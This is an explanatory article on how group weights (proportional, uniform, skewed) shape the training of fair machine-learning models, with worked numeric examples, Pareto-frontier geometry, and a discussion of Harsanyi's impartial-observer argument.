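# Choosing group weights in fair machine learning: proportional, uniform and skewed weightings

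## Group risks and the weights that combine them

Fair machine learning studies how a model's errors fall on different groups of people, and how to train models that treat those groups acceptably. A bank that predicts who will repay a loan, or a hospital that predicts which patients are likely to die, usually uses one model for everyone, and that model may be wrong about some groups far more often than about others. Training minimizes a single number, so whoever trains the model has to combine the errors in all the groups into one number, usually with a weighted sum. The weights in that sum, called group weights, matter whenever a change to the model would help one group and hurt another.

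### From loss to group risk

A loss is a number that measures how bad a single prediction was. *Classification*, a chapter of an online textbook on fairness in machine learning, introduces it by assigning a number to each way a yes-or-no prediction can turn out. In the simplest case, a wrong prediction has a loss of 1 and a right one has a loss of 0. The two kinds of wrong prediction can also have different losses. For example, a bank might consider it worse to lend to someone who defaults than to turn away someone who would have repaid.

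A model's risk is its average loss over a population. With 0-or-1 loss, the risk is the fraction of people the model gets wrong. All the examples below use this loss, so a risk of 0.12 means the model is wrong about 12% of people.

A sensitive feature is an attribute, such as sex or ethnicity, that divides the population into groups to compare. The group risk L_s is the average loss over the members of group s.

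Now take a population of 1,000 people, of whom 900 belong to group A and 100 to group B. Suppose a model is wrong about 90 people in A and 30 people in B. The group risks are 90/900 = 0.10 for A and 30/100 = 0.30 for B, so members of B face three times the error rate. Overall the model is wrong about 120 people in 1,000, a risk of 0.12. There is a second way to reach the same figure, which is to multiply each group risk by the group's population share p_s and add up:

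0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.09 + 0.03 = 0.12

This works for any number of groups, provided they don't overlap and cover everybody:

overall risk = sum over groups of p_s × L_s

The identity is simple arithmetic, and *Representation Matters* (Rolf, Worledge and colleagues, 2021) starts from it to study how the make-up of a dataset affects each group. The identity requires a loss that is computed separately for each person and then averaged, as most common losses are.

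The identity implies that ordinary training, which minimises average loss, already weights each group by its population share. An engineer who never looks at the sensitive feature still weights A at 0.9 and B at 0.1. If B's error rate rose from 0.30 to 0.40, the overall risk would rise by 0.01, the same increase as if A's error rate rose from 0.10 to a little over 0.11.

### Putting other weights in the sum

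Once the shares are visible as weights, one can replace them. Williamson and Menon (2019), in *Fairness risk measures*, do this in a short passage near the end of their paper (section 6.1). They keep the group risks and swap the population shares for any set of group weights ν_s (the Greek letter nu), non-negative and summing to 1:

weighted risk = sum over groups of ν_s × L_s

The notation for this sum varies. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) uses λ for the weights and puts them in the objective of a "planner", which is reasonable because somebody sets them. A weighted sum is the simplest aggregator (a rule for turning the list of group risks into one number), though others are possible. Ordinary training is a case of it.

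Proportional weights set ν_s equal to p_s, which gives the ordinary risk and counts every person equally. Uniform weights are the same for every group, whatever its size, so with two groups each gets 0.5. Skewed weights differ from both and are chosen to make a particular group's risk count for more.

Whether a pair of weights is skewed depends on the sizes of the groups. Williamson and Menon illustrate favouring a group with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. These weights are heavily skewed if the two groups are the same size, in which case proportional and uniform weights are identical. In the population above, however, 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B are the proportional weights, so they favour neither group beyond its share of the population.

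The phrase "inverse weighting" causes some confusion here, because people apply it to two different things. Kumar and Rose (2026), in *Data augmentation for the generalizability and transportability of fairness*, write uniform weighting as a plain average of the groups' average losses. They then show that it amounts to multiplying each example's loss by the size of the dataset, divided by the size of the example's group times the number of groups. For 1,000 examples that is 1,000/(100 × 2) = 5 for a member of B and 1,000/(900 × 2), or about 0.56, for a member of A. The weight on an example is inversely related to the size of its group, and the groups come out equal, since 100 × 5 and 900 × 0.56 are both 500. (Resampling members of B until there are 900 of them has the same effect on average.)

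*A minimax framework for quantifying risk-fairness trade-off in regression* (Chzhen and Schreuder, 2020) lists three natural choices of weights: "proportional", "inverse" and "equal". Its inverse weights apply to whole groups, so group A gets a weight of 0.1 and group B, the minority, gets 0.9. A practitioner who reports inverse weights may therefore mean uniform group weights or weights skewed strongly towards the minority, so the formula is worth checking.

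### A choice between two models

Model 1, the one above, has risks of 0.10 in A and 0.30 in B. Model 2, another candidate for the same population, has risks of 0.14 in A and 0.18 in B, so it is somewhat worse for A and much better for B. Which model has the lower total depends on the group weights.

| Weight on A | Weight on B | Kind of weights | Model 1 | Model 2 | Lower total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
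| 0.90 | 0.10 | proportional | 0.120 | 0.144 | Model 1 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | skewed towards B | 0.140 | 0.148 | Model 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | skewed towards B | 0.150 | 0.150 | tie |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | uniform | 0.200 | 0.160 | Model 2 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | inverse, skewed towards B | 0.280 | 0.176 | Model 2 |

If w is the weight on B, model 1 has a total of 0.10 + 0.20w and model 2 has a total of 0.14 + 0.04w. The totals are equal when 0.16w = 0.04, which gives w = 0.25. Model 1 has the lower total when w is below 0.25, and model 2 does when w is above it.

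Moving from model 1 to model 2 raises A's risk by 0.04 and lowers B's by 0.12, three times as much. The move therefore lowers the weighted total only when B's weight is more than a third of A's, which means above 0.25 when the two weights sum to 1. Doubling B's weight from 0.10 to 0.20 leaves it below that threshold, so the choice of model doesn't change. Someone could truthfully report giving the minority twice its proportional weight and still have chosen the same model.

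Model 1 makes 90 errors in A and 30 in B, for a total of 120. Model 2 makes 126 in A and 18 in B, for a total of 144. Uniform weights therefore lead to a model with 24 more errors in total but much closer error rates in the two groups. On net, 36 people in A get a worse result and 12 people in B get a better one. People who agree on every number in the table could still disagree about whether that is a good trade.

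Comparing totals only makes sense along a row of the table, where the weights are the same for both models. Model 1 has a total of 0.12 under one set of weights and 0.20 under another, but it makes the same 120 errors in both cases. The weights matter here only because the groups' interests conflict. A third model with risks of 0.09 in A and 0.17 in B would have a lower total than both of the others at every possible weighting.

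### Micro-averages and macro-averages

Uniform and proportional group weights correspond to two averages long used to evaluate classifiers. As Stanford NLP's *Evaluation of text classification* explains, a macro-average is the simple average of the results for each class, while a micro-average pools all the individual decisions and computes one result from the pool. When the results are error rates for groups of people, the macro-average is exactly the uniformly weighted risk and the micro-average is exactly the proportionally weighted risk.

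For other measures, micro-averaging corresponds less closely to weighting groups by population share. Stanford NLP's worked example concerns precision, the fraction of a classifier's "yes" labels that are correct. In one class the classifier labels 20 documents "yes", 10 of them correctly, for a precision of 0.5. In another it labels 100 "yes", 90 of them correctly, for a precision of 0.9. The macro-average is 0.7, and the micro-average is 100 correct labels out of 120, or about 0.83. The micro-average implicitly weights the classes by their shares of the "yes" labels, 20/120 and 100/120, which would change if the classifier changed. So a micro-averaged precision across groups of people does not weight the groups by their population shares.

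The choice of average can change which system looks best. Stanford NLP compares a support vector machine with a nearest-neighbour classifier on a standard collection of newswire articles sorted into 90 topics. It scores them on F1, which combines precision with recall (the fraction of true cases the classifier finds). The support vector machine leads by 89 to 86 on the micro-average, but the two tie at 60 on the macro-average because its advantage lay in the big topics. Both scores drop by more than 25 points because both systems did badly on small topics, some of which had only about ten positive training examples. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives a smaller example, in which a classifier that gets 80 of 100 cases right has a micro-averaged recall of 80.0% but a macro-averaged recall of 74.4%, because it finds only half the cases in one class.

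The classes in these examples are outcomes to predict, such as the topic of an article. Williamson and Menon liken uniform group weights to the "balanced error", which averages error rates over outcomes in the same way. Other work averages over groups of people directly. *A Scalable Multi Task Learning Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements* (2026) studies how people from different backgrounds disagree about which posts are toxic. It relies mainly on macro-averages, so that small demographic groups count as much as large ones, but also reports micro-averages.

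Reporting a macro-average is a weaker step than training with uniform weights. If a team trains a model with the usual proportional weights and then publishes its macro-average, that number has not affected the model. It has some effect if the team also uses it to choose between finished models, as in the two-model example.

### Proportional to which population?

Proportional weights require a count of each group's members, and there is often more than one count to choose from. Ordinary training uses each group's share of the training sample, which may be quite different from its share of the population the model will serve.

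*Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) describes a health-risk model trained on data from academic medical centres. A minority group makes up 10% of that data but 30% of the region where doctors will use the model. If the two-model example uses the sample's shares, model 1 has the lower total risk, 0.120 against 0.144 for model 2. With the region's shares, model 2 has the lower total, 0.152 against 0.160. The choice changes because the crossing point, a minority share of 0.25, lies between the two shares. The region's shares count every person there equally, so they don't favour the minority.

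The standard correction, described by Rolf and colleagues, multiplies each example's loss by its group's share of the population divided by that group's share of the sample. In this example, the factor is 3 for the minority and about 0.78 for everyone else. This only restores proportional weights for the right population, though the factors alone can look like special treatment for the minority.

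Gaps of this size occur in real data. Kumar and Rose trained models to predict deaths among heart-failure patients on records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center and tested them at Stanford's hospital. Asian patients accounted for 1,034 of 43,663 hospitalisations (about 2.4%) at Beth Israel and 5,420 of 37,008 (about 14.6%) at Stanford between 2021 and 2024. Black patients accounted for about 17% at Beth Israel and about 8% at Stanford. Because these figures count hospitalisations, weights proportional to them would treat each stay equally and so give more weight to patients who were admitted more often.

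The people a model affects may not be the people who labelled its data. In the toxic-post research, both the annotators and the people the posts attack belong to demographic groups, and the framework tracks both sets of groups. When a model misses a hateful post, the harm falls on the group it targets, whose members may not have labelled any posts. Weights proportional to the sizes of the annotators' groups mostly reflect whom the researchers recruited. It isn't obvious whether proportional weights should instead be based on the number of people in each targeted group, the number of those people who use the platform, or the number of attacks on each group.

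Asiaee and Aryan allow the target shares to come from a census or from a policy decision. Shares set by policy can make proportional weights hard to distinguish from skewed ones. If an agency specifies that a model should perform as though a group made up 30% of the population when it actually makes up 10%, the arithmetic is the same as for deliberately skewed weights.

Even a correct count can go out of date. At Stanford the Asian share of hospitalisations was about 12% in 2016–2019, a couple of percentage points lower than in the later period. A model can also cause such a change. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of work on models that alter the populations they make predictions about, describes a setup by Jin and colleagues in which deploying a model shifts the proportions of two groups among its users but changes nothing else about them. If members of B tended to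 leave a service that kept making errors about them, B's share of users would fall below 10%, and weights recomputed from the new user count would give B's errors even less influence on the next model.

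## How a change of weights moves the trained model

Doubling B's weight did not change which model was chosen, because there were only two finished models to choose from. Training normally searches a continuous range of models, where even a small change in the group weights tends to change the result. The simplest case is a model with one adjustable number.

### One prediction for everybody

Suppose a model predicts the same number, θ, for every person. The true outcome averages 0 in group A and 10 in group B. The loss is the square of the difference between prediction and outcome (squared loss), which suits predictions of quantities.

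A's risk is lowest at θ = 0 and B's at θ = 10. Some risk remains even there, because individual outcomes vary around the group average, and no choice of θ can remove it. The part that θ does control is the excess risk, the amount by which a group's risk exceeds its own minimum. This is θ² for A and (θ − 10)² for B. With a weight of w on B and 1 − w on A, training minimises

(1 − w) × θ² + w × (θ − 10)²

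Setting the derivative to zero gives 2(1 − w)θ + 2w(θ − 10) = 0, so θ = 10w. The trained model is the weighted mean of the two groups' best values.

| Weight on A | Weight on B | θ | Excess risk in A | Excess risk in B | Average over the population |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 81 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 2 | 4 | 64 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 9 | 81 | 1 | 73 |

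Under proportional weights, B's excess risk is 81 times A's. Doubling B's weight lowers B's excess risk by 17, raises A's by 3, and raises the population average by only 1. Later increases in B's weight raise A's excess risk more. Moving from uniform weights to 0.1 for A and 0.9 for B lowers B's excess risk by 24 but raises A's by 56.

Gradient descent, the usual training method, reaches these values in small steps. At each step it computes the slope of the weighted total and moves θ downhill. At θ = 1 with proportional weights, A contributes 0.9 × 2 × 1 = 1.8 to the slope and B contributes 0.1 × 2 × (−9) = −1.8, so the two cancel and θ does not move. With uniform weights, the contributions at the same θ are 1 and −9, so the slope is −8. With a step size of 0.1, θ moves to 1.8, then 2.44, then about 2.95, and continues in smaller and smaller steps towards 5, where the contributions cancel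 again. The data and the form of the model stay the same throughout, and the weights only rescale each group's contribution to the slope.

Adding weight to B can either narrow or widen the gap between the two groups' excess risks. The gap is 80 under proportional weights, 0 under uniform weights, and 80 again with weights of 0.1 on A and 0.9 on B, but now A is worse off. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* makes the general point that moving the weights towards the point of equal risk narrows the gap, and moving them past that point can widen the gap.

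### Why a group's own risk never rises with its weight

In the table, B's risk falls every time B's weight rises. With two groups, raising a group's weight either lowers that group's risk at the optimum or leaves it unchanged, for any loss and any set of models.

To prove it for B, divide the weighted total by A's weight, which doesn't affect which model comes out lowest. Training then minimises L_A + r × L_B, where r is B's weight divided by A's. Now raise the ratio from r₁ to r₂. Call the trained model's risks A₁ and B₁ before the change and A₂ and B₂ after it. Each model is the best one under its own ratio, so

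A₁ + r₁B₁ ≤ A₂ + r₁B₂

A₂ + r₂B₂ ≤ A₁ + r₂B₁

Add the two lines. A₁ and A₂ appear on both sides and cancel, and what remains rearranges to

(r₂ − r₁) × (B₂ − B₁) ≤ 0

Since r₂ is larger than r₁, B₂ cannot be larger than B₁.

Under this rule, changing the weights may change nothing, as in the two-model example. For linear regression with squared loss, *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* proves a stricter version, in which any increase in one group's weight strictly lowers that group's risk and strictly raises the other's, provided the two groups' best models differ.

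With three groups, the rule needs a condition. Suppose the best values for A, B and C are 0, 10 and 20, with weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. The weighted mean is 10, which is ideal for B. If the weights change to 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the mean becomes 15. B's weight rises by half, but its excess risk rises from 0 to 25 because C's weight rises too. The rule still holds if all the other groups' weights shrink in the same proportion, since the proof can then treat those groups as one. It also assumes that training finds the exact minimum of the true risks, which small samples or large networks can prevent.

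### The frontier and the line that touches it

Plotting each available model as a point, with A's risk on the horizontal axis and B's on the vertical axis, makes it easier to see which models a weighting can select. Better models lie towards the bottom left. The lower-left edge, called the Pareto frontier, consists of the models for which no other model is better for one group without being worse for the other. In the one-number example, measured in excess risk, the frontier is a curve that runs from (0, 100), A's best model, to (100, 0), B's best. It bows towards the bottom-left corner and passes through (1, 81), (25, 25) and (81, 1).

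Points with the same weighted total lie on a straight line whose slope is minus A's weight divided by B's. The trained model is the first point such a line touches as it slides outwards from the corner at a fixed slope. Changing the weights tilts the line and so moves the point of contact along the curve. With proportional weights, the slope is −9 and the line touches the curve at (1, 81), where the curve has the same slope. With uniform weights, the slope is −1 and the line touches at (25, 25). With weights of 0.1 for A and 0.9 for B, the slope is −1/9 and the line touches at (81, 1).

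The slope also gives the rate at which B's risk falls as A's rises. At (1, 81), a slight increase in θ would lower B's risk by nine units for every unit it added to A's. Proportional weights give A nine times B's weight, so these changes cancel in the weighted sum and the optimum is at this point. With uniform weights, the optimum is at a larger θ, where B's risk falls by one unit for each unit added to A's.

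Minimizing a weighted sum of group risks with positive weights always gives a model on the Pareto frontier, since any model that was better for one group and no worse for the other would have a lower total. Other ways of pursuing fairness don't guarantee this. One common method keeps the ordinary proportional objective and adds a penalty for unfairness. Tanji, Vaiter and Laguel (2026), in *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization*, tried this with logistic regression on three samples of employment data, with men and women as the groups and a penalty based on individual fairness, which holds that similar people should get similar predictions. As they varied the strength of the penalty, the models moved well away from the frontier on all three samples, to points where some other model would have served one group better without serving the other worse. They also point out that the guarantee fails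 when the weights depend on the outcome as well as the group, as in several popular reweighting schemes, because the total is then no longer a weighted sum of group risks.

### Models that no weights select

Changing the weights cannot always reach every model on the frontier. In the earlier example, model 1 has risks of 0.10 in A and 0.30 in B, and model 2 has risks of 0.14 and 0.18. A compromise model with risks of 0.125 and 0.25 is also on the frontier, because neither of the others beats it for both groups. Its weighted total is 0.125 + 0.125w, where w is B's weight. That is lower than model 1's total only if w is above 1/3, and lower than model 2's only if w is below about 0.18. No value of w satisfies both conditions, so no weighting selects the compromise.

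On the plot, the compromise lies above the straight line joining the other two models. The frontier has a dent there, called a non-convex stretch, and a straight line sliding outwards touches the points on either side of the dent but not the bottom of it. *Double Fairness Policy Learning* (2026) gives an example with three decision policies, all on the frontier, in which weighted sums find two and miss the one with the highest value.

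The models that no weighting can produce may be the ones people most want. Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, studied linear networks that perform several prediction tasks at once, where tasks take the place of groups. The tasks share one layer, and each has its own final step. When the shared layer is narrower than the number of tasks, the tasks compete for it, and the achievable errors form several curved surfaces that meet at creases. In a three-task example, a model with balanced performance lay at one of these creases, and no weighting could produce it.

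Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026) show in *Maximin Relative Improvement* that the Pareto frontier has no dents if the loss is convex (bowl-shaped, like squared loss), any blend of two allowed models is also allowed, and some technical conditions hold. Linear and logistic regression qualify under standard assumptions, so weights can reach the whole Pareto frontier for these models. The theorem doesn't cover 0-or-1 loss, which jumps from 0 to 1, or neural networks whose loss is not convex in their parameters.

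One remedy is to combine the weighted risks differently. Wei and Niethammer (2020), in *The Fairness-Accuracy Pareto Front*, use Chebyshev scalarisation, which minimises the largest weighted term instead of the sum of the terms. They plot accuracy against fairness rather than one group's risk against another's, but the geometry is the same. With weights of 2/3 on A and 1/3 on B, the largest weighted risk is 0.100 for model 1, 0.093 for model 2 and 0.083 for the compromise, so this method selects the compromise.

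Another remedy is a lottery. Using model 1 for a random 3/8 of people and model 2 for the rest gives average risks of 0.125 in A and 0.225 in B, which is as good as the compromise for A and better for B. The compromise is therefore no longer on the frontier once lotteries are allowed. But weights still can't single out this lottery, because at w = 0.25 every mixture of the two models has the same total, and at any other w one of the pure models has the lowest total. A lottery can also give two people with identical records different decisions, which may be hard to defend to the one who does worse.

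### Balanced and skewed groups

The Pareto frontier does not include the gap between the groups as a criterion. Liang, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm Design*, add it as a third. A model is on their fairness-accuracy frontier if no other model lowers A's error, B's error or the absolute gap between them without raising another of the three. The frontier can therefore include models with higher error for both groups than some alternative, provided the gap is smaller. Some people prefer such outcomes. In an experiment on dividing money that Liang and colleagues cite, 31% of subjects chose allocations that were more equal but left nobody better off.

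The effect of the third criterion depends on which group has the lower error under each group's best model. The groups are balanced if A has the lower error under A's best model and B has the lower error under B's. They are skewed towards one group if that group has the lower error under both models. Liang and colleagues prove that when the groups are balanced, the fairness-accuracy frontier is the same as the Pareto frontier. When the groups are skewed, it also includes a stretch along which both groups' errors rise and the gap between them shrinks.

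The one-number model can show both cases. The leftover risk from individual variation made no difference to θ, but it does count towards the gap. If outcomes vary equally in both groups, the groups are balanced, and their risks are equal at θ = 5. If instead A's outcomes don't vary at all and B's have a variance of 150, the risks at θ = 0 are 0 for A and 250 for B. At θ = 10, B's best value, they are 100 and 150. A has the lower risk at both ends, so the groups are skewed towards A. The risks are equal only at θ = 12.5, which is past B's best value. Both are 156.25 there, higher than either group's risk at θ = 10.

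No group weights give θ = 12.5, because a weighted mean of 0 and 10 never exceeds 10. Going beyond 10 requires adding a penalty on the gap between the groups' risks to the objective. Liang and colleagues show that weights plus such a penalty can reach the whole frontier. While B has the higher risk, a penalty of γ × (L_B − L_A) adds γ to B's weight and subtracts γ from A's. With uniform weights and γ = 0.6, the effective weights are −0.1 on A and 1.1 on B, and θ is 11. Once γ exceeds A's original weight, A's effective weight is negative, so the objective favors a higher risk on A.

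Differences in averages therefore tend to make groups balanced, and differences in predictability to make them skewed. For linear regression, *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* shows that groups are balanced as long as their unpredictable variation differs by no more than the extra loss from applying the other group's best model. In the example, that extra loss is 100, so a variance of 150 in B was enough to skew the groups.

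The distinction between balanced and skewed inputs matters for proposals to close a gap by making a model less accurate for everyone, such as by removing a useful input. *Algorithm Design* (2026), the version published in the *Journal of Political Economy*, concludes that fairness can justify such a step if and only if the inputs are skewed. With balanced inputs, some other model would be at least as good on all three criteria and better on one, however much weight a designer put on equality.

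### When the weights hardly matter

A direct way to check how much two groups conflict is to train a separate model for each group and evaluate both models on both groups. These models are the ends of the Pareto frontier, so they bound what any weighting can achieve.

Liang and colleagues ran this check on two medical datasets. The first has records of 48,784 patients, and the task was to predict who would have more than six active chronic illnesses the following year. The model trained for Black patients misclassified 4.2% of Black patients and 1.9% of White patients. The model trained for White patients misclassified 4.9% of Black patients and 1.8% of White patients. White patients have the lower error under both models, so the groups are skewed. Going from one extreme of the weights to the other would change Black patients' error by only 0.7 percentage points, so most of the gap would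 remain whatever the weights. The second dataset has 101,766 hospital records of people with diabetes, and the task was to predict readmission. Error rates for women and men were all between 39.3% and 39.4%, whichever group the model was trained for, so the choice of weights would make almost no difference to either group's error.

Groups do not conflict when the same predictor is best for all of them. This happens if group membership adds no information about the outcome beyond a person's other features, and the model is flexible enough to use those features fully. The groups can still have very different error rates, for example because one group's outcomes are harder to predict, but no weighting will give any group a better model than the shared best one.

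Conflict also disappears if the model may use group membership and is flexible enough to treat the groups separately. In the one-number example, it would predict 0 for A and 10 for B, and both excess risks would be zero under any weights. Liang and colleagues show that the achievable errors then fill a rectangle on the plot, and a sliding line with positive weights always touches the same corner. A linear model with an added term for group membership is not flexible enough if income predicts repayment differently in A and in B. It can raise or lower all of B's predictions by the same amount, but the shared coefficient on income still creates a conflict between the groups. In the networks that Hu and colleagues studied, every task likewise reaches its own optimum under any weights once the shared layer is at least as wide as the number of tasks.

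Rothblum and Yona (2021), in *Multi-group Agnostic PAC Learnability*, take a more ambitious approach. They start with a benchmark class of models, such as all linear classifiers, and a list of groups that may overlap. They look for a single predictor whose loss in each group is at most slightly higher than that of the best benchmark model for that group. This is possible because the predictor doesn't have to belong to the benchmark class. If groups A and B each have a good linear classifier but no single linear classifier works for both, the learner can output a more complex model. When the groups don't overlap, that model can apply each group's classifier to its own members. Overlap makes this harder because the two classifiers may disagree about someone who belongs to both groups.

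The approach works for any loss that averages individual losses, including 0-or-1 loss and squared loss. It also works for calibration, which requires, for example, that about 80% of the cases given a probability of 0.8 turn out positive. It can fail for a weighted mix of false positive and false negative rates. The false positive rate is the fraction of actual negatives that a model labels positive, so a single false positive counts for more in a group with few actual negatives. The best prediction for someone in two overlapping groups may then be positive under one group's loss and negative under the other's. The approach fails in the same way for some mixtures of accuracy and individual fairness. Rothblum and Yona trace the difference to whether the best prediction for a person depends only on that person's features and chance of a positive outcome, or also on who else is in the group.

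For losses that pass this test and that samples can estimate reliably, their algorithm first learns a probability for each person, such that outcomes simulated from these probabilities are indistinguishable from real ones under a set of statistical checks, one for each pairing of a group with a benchmark model. It then converts each probability into the prediction that minimises the loss. The number of examples it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, although smaller groups require more data.

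The guarantee is limited because Rothblum and Yona define groups by the features the model sees. In the one-number example the model sees no features, so it cannot tell members of B from members of A, and the guarantee does not protect B. The guarantee is equally weak if the benchmark class contains only models that perform badly for a group. They note that someone who wanted to discriminate could deliberately delete the features that identify a group or choose such a benchmark class.

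### Why one group-blind model is so common

Using group membership can resolve the conflict, but there are several reasons to train a model without it. Anti-discrimination rules in areas such as lending and hiring often discourage separate models for different groups. An organisation that never recorded its customers' ethnicity cannot use it in a model. Some people also object on principle. For example, some doctors want race removed from clinical prediction tools even though they accept that it helps predict outcomes for both groups.

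A flexible model with enough features may treat groups differently even without a group label, because those features can predict group membership. Liang and colleagues cite evidence that purchase data can identify people's gender almost perfectly. The conflict over weights is sharpest when the model is simple or its features predict group membership poorly.

True blindness to group identity can increase error. In the one-number example, the most equal blind model leaves each group with an excess risk of 25, while a model that used group identity would leave both with none. Liang and colleagues consider a regulator who decides which inputs a model may use while someone else trains it purely for accuracy. Under mild conditions, banning group identity as an input leaves every such regulator worse off, whatever their view of equality, if and only if the groups are strictly balanced. Liu and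 Molinari (2024), in *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, restate this condition as the two groups' best points lying on opposite sides of the line of equal errors on the plot. When the groups are skewed, the ban leaves some regulators no worse off.

The loss from sharing one model across groups can also be small in practice. When Liang and colleagues allowed separate linear models for each group in the two medical datasets, designers who cared only about total error, or only about the gap between groups, gained almost nothing. Only those who cared about both gained noticeably.

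## Uniform weights: equal groups and unequal persons

People often describe uniform weights as treating the groups equally, but that phrase can mean giving every person the same weight, giving every group the same weight, or aiming for the same error rate in every group. With 900 people in group A and 100 in group B, these aims generally lead to three different models.

### Weight per person

Group weights on their own don't show how much one individual's error counts. To find that out, divide each group's weight by its population share. The result, ν_s / p_s, is the weight per person. It averages 1 over the whole population, and under proportional weights it is exactly 1 for everybody. Under uniform weights it is

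0.5 / 0.9 = 0.56 for a member of A

0.5 / 0.1 = 5 for a member of B

Kumar and Rose apply these same factors to single examples. One error in B adds as much to the total as nine errors in A, because A is nine times as large. If B made up 1% of the population, an error in B would count as much as 99 errors in A.

Of the two finished models, model 2 has the lower total when an error in B counts for more than three errors in A. In this population, giving each group the same weight means counting an error in B nine times as much as an error in A, so model 2 has the lower total under uniform weights. The policy probably strikes more people as fair when it is described in terms of groups rather than individual errors.

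### Same weights, different error rates

Uniform weights don't guarantee equal errors. In the model that predicts one number θ for everybody, they gave both groups an excess risk of 25, but the groups' total risks were equal only because both groups were equally hard to predict. Suppose instead that A's outcomes don't vary, while B's have a variance of 20. The variance adds 20 to B's risk at every θ, so uniform weights still give θ = 5, but the risks are now 25 in A and 45 in B.

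To equalise them, solve

θ² = (θ − 10)² + 20

which gives θ = 6 and a risk of 36 in each group. Since θ is ten times B's weight, the weights have to be 0.4 on A and 0.6 on B.

| What is equal | Weights on A and B | Weight per person in A and B | θ | Risk in A | Risk in B | Average over people | Average over groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| weight per person | 0.9, 0.1 | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 101 | 11 | 51 |
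| weight per group | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.56, 5 | 5 | 25 | 45 | 27 | 35 |
| error per group | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.44, 6 | 6 | 36 | 36 | 36 | 36 |

Proportional weights give the lowest average error over people, and uniform weights give the lowest average error over groups. Making the two groups' errors equal raises both averages above these minimums and requires counting an error in B 13.5 times as much as one in A.

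If the extra variance of 20 were in A's outcomes instead, equalizing the two groups' errors would require weights of 0.6 on A and 0.4 on B, so the minority, B, would get less than its uniform weight of 0.5.

Williamson and Menon call a model perfectly fair if every group has the same average loss. They also suggest uniform weights as a way to treat two groups equally "in terms of risk". As the table shows, a model can have uniform weights without being perfectly fair by their definition.

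Williamson and Menon add a penalty for the spread of the group risks, such as their standard deviation, to bring the risks closer together. The group weights also affect this penalty. For two groups, they give the standard deviation as half the gap between the risks, but this holds only when the groups have equal weights. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, it is 0.3 times the gap. Model 1's gap of 0.20 therefore adds 0.10 to the penalty under uniform weights but only 0.06 under proportional ones. A developer who keeps proportional weights and relies on the penalty to protect B gets a weaker penalty than the formula gives.

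### The balanced error

Williamson and Menon liken uniform group weights to the balanced error, which averages the error rate among people whose true outcome is positive and the error rate among those whose true outcome is negative. Suppose 1% of patients have a disease and a model predicts that everyone is healthy. The model is wrong about only 1% of patients, but it misses every sick patient, so its balanced error is 50%, the same as that expected from tossing a coin.

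Uniform group weights can expose a similar failure. If a model is always right about A and no better than a coin toss for B, its overall error of 0.05 looks excellent, but its uniformly weighted error is 0.25. This is a good reason to report the uniform average but a weaker reason to train on it, because knowing that a model has learned nothing about B doesn't settle how many errors in A are worth accepting to fix the problem.

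Balancing the outcomes also doesn't balance the groups. Suppose 300 of the 900 people in A have a positive outcome and only 10 of the 100 in B do. If training gives the positives and the negatives the same total weight, each positive case gets more weight than each negative one. Only 10 of the 310 positives are in B, so B's share of the total weight falls from 10% to about 8%. A developer who balances the outcomes to help the minority could end up harming it.

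### Harsanyi's observer

Williamson and Menon justify uniform weights morally by appealing to John Harsanyi, an economist who defended utilitarianism (the view that the best arrangement is the one with the most wellbeing). They cite a 1977 book of his and write that uniform weights form the basis of his "principle of justice", but Harsanyi's argument is about persons, not groups.

Harsanyi (1975) sets out the argument in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* Someone who prefers capitalism because he knows he would be rich under it is expressing a personal preference. He makes a moral judgement if he chooses between social systems as though he didn't know who he would be. In a society of n individuals, he assumes a probability of 1/n of taking the place of each person, from the best-off to the worst-off. A rational chooser then picks the system with the highest expected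 utility, where utility measures how well things go for a person. Because the probabilities are equal, expected utility is the average utility of everyone in the society.

*The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics* (Mongin, 2001) traces several versions of Harsanyi's argument, in which he kept the individual as the unit. In the 1953 version, the observer had "exactly the same chance of obtaining the first position", the second, and so on up to the last. By "position" Harsanyi meant one individual's place, not a social class. In 1955 he added that the observer must judge each place by the tastes of the person who holds it. *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism* quotes the 1955 paper's conclusion that social welfare is the "arithmetical mean of the utilities of all individuals in the society". The 1977 version was more formal and covered social arrangements in general, whereas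 the 1953 version was about incomes.

An observer with an equal chance of being any of the 1,000 people has a 0.9 chance of being in A and a 0.1 chance of being in B. If every error reduces utility by the same amount, the expected loss is 0.120 under model 1 and 0.144 under model 2, the same totals as under proportional weights, so this observer picks model 1.

Uniform weights match a different lottery, in which a coin toss picks the group and a random draw then picks a member of it. Each member of B has a 1 in 200 chance of being picked, and each member of A has a 1 in 1,800 chance. Harsanyi's argument supports that lottery only if the groups are the same size. Williamson and Menon omit this condition from their passage on choosing weights. They include it elsewhere in their paper, where they link the average of the group risks to Harsanyi when the sensitive feature has a uniform distribution.

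Because Harsanyi averages utilities, a more harmful error counts for more in his calculation. His observer would prefer model 2 if a member of B lost more than three times as much utility from an error as a member of A did. The reason for that preference would be the greater harm, not the size of either group.

Ignorance can lead to uniform weights, but only for an observer who knows less than Harsanyi's. Mongin divides the argument into two steps, from impartiality to ignorance and from ignorance to equal chances, and finds the second especially easy to criticise. It relies on a principle associated with Laplace, that someone with no information should treat all possibilities as equally likely. A familiar problem with this principle is that the answer depends on how one lists the possibilities. The chance of being in B is 0.1 if one lists the 1,000 people and 0.5 if one lists the two groups.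 So an observer who knew that A and B existed but not how large they were might well settle on uniform weights. Harsanyi's observer, however, knows how the society is made up but not his own place in it, and a developer can usually find out the group sizes too.

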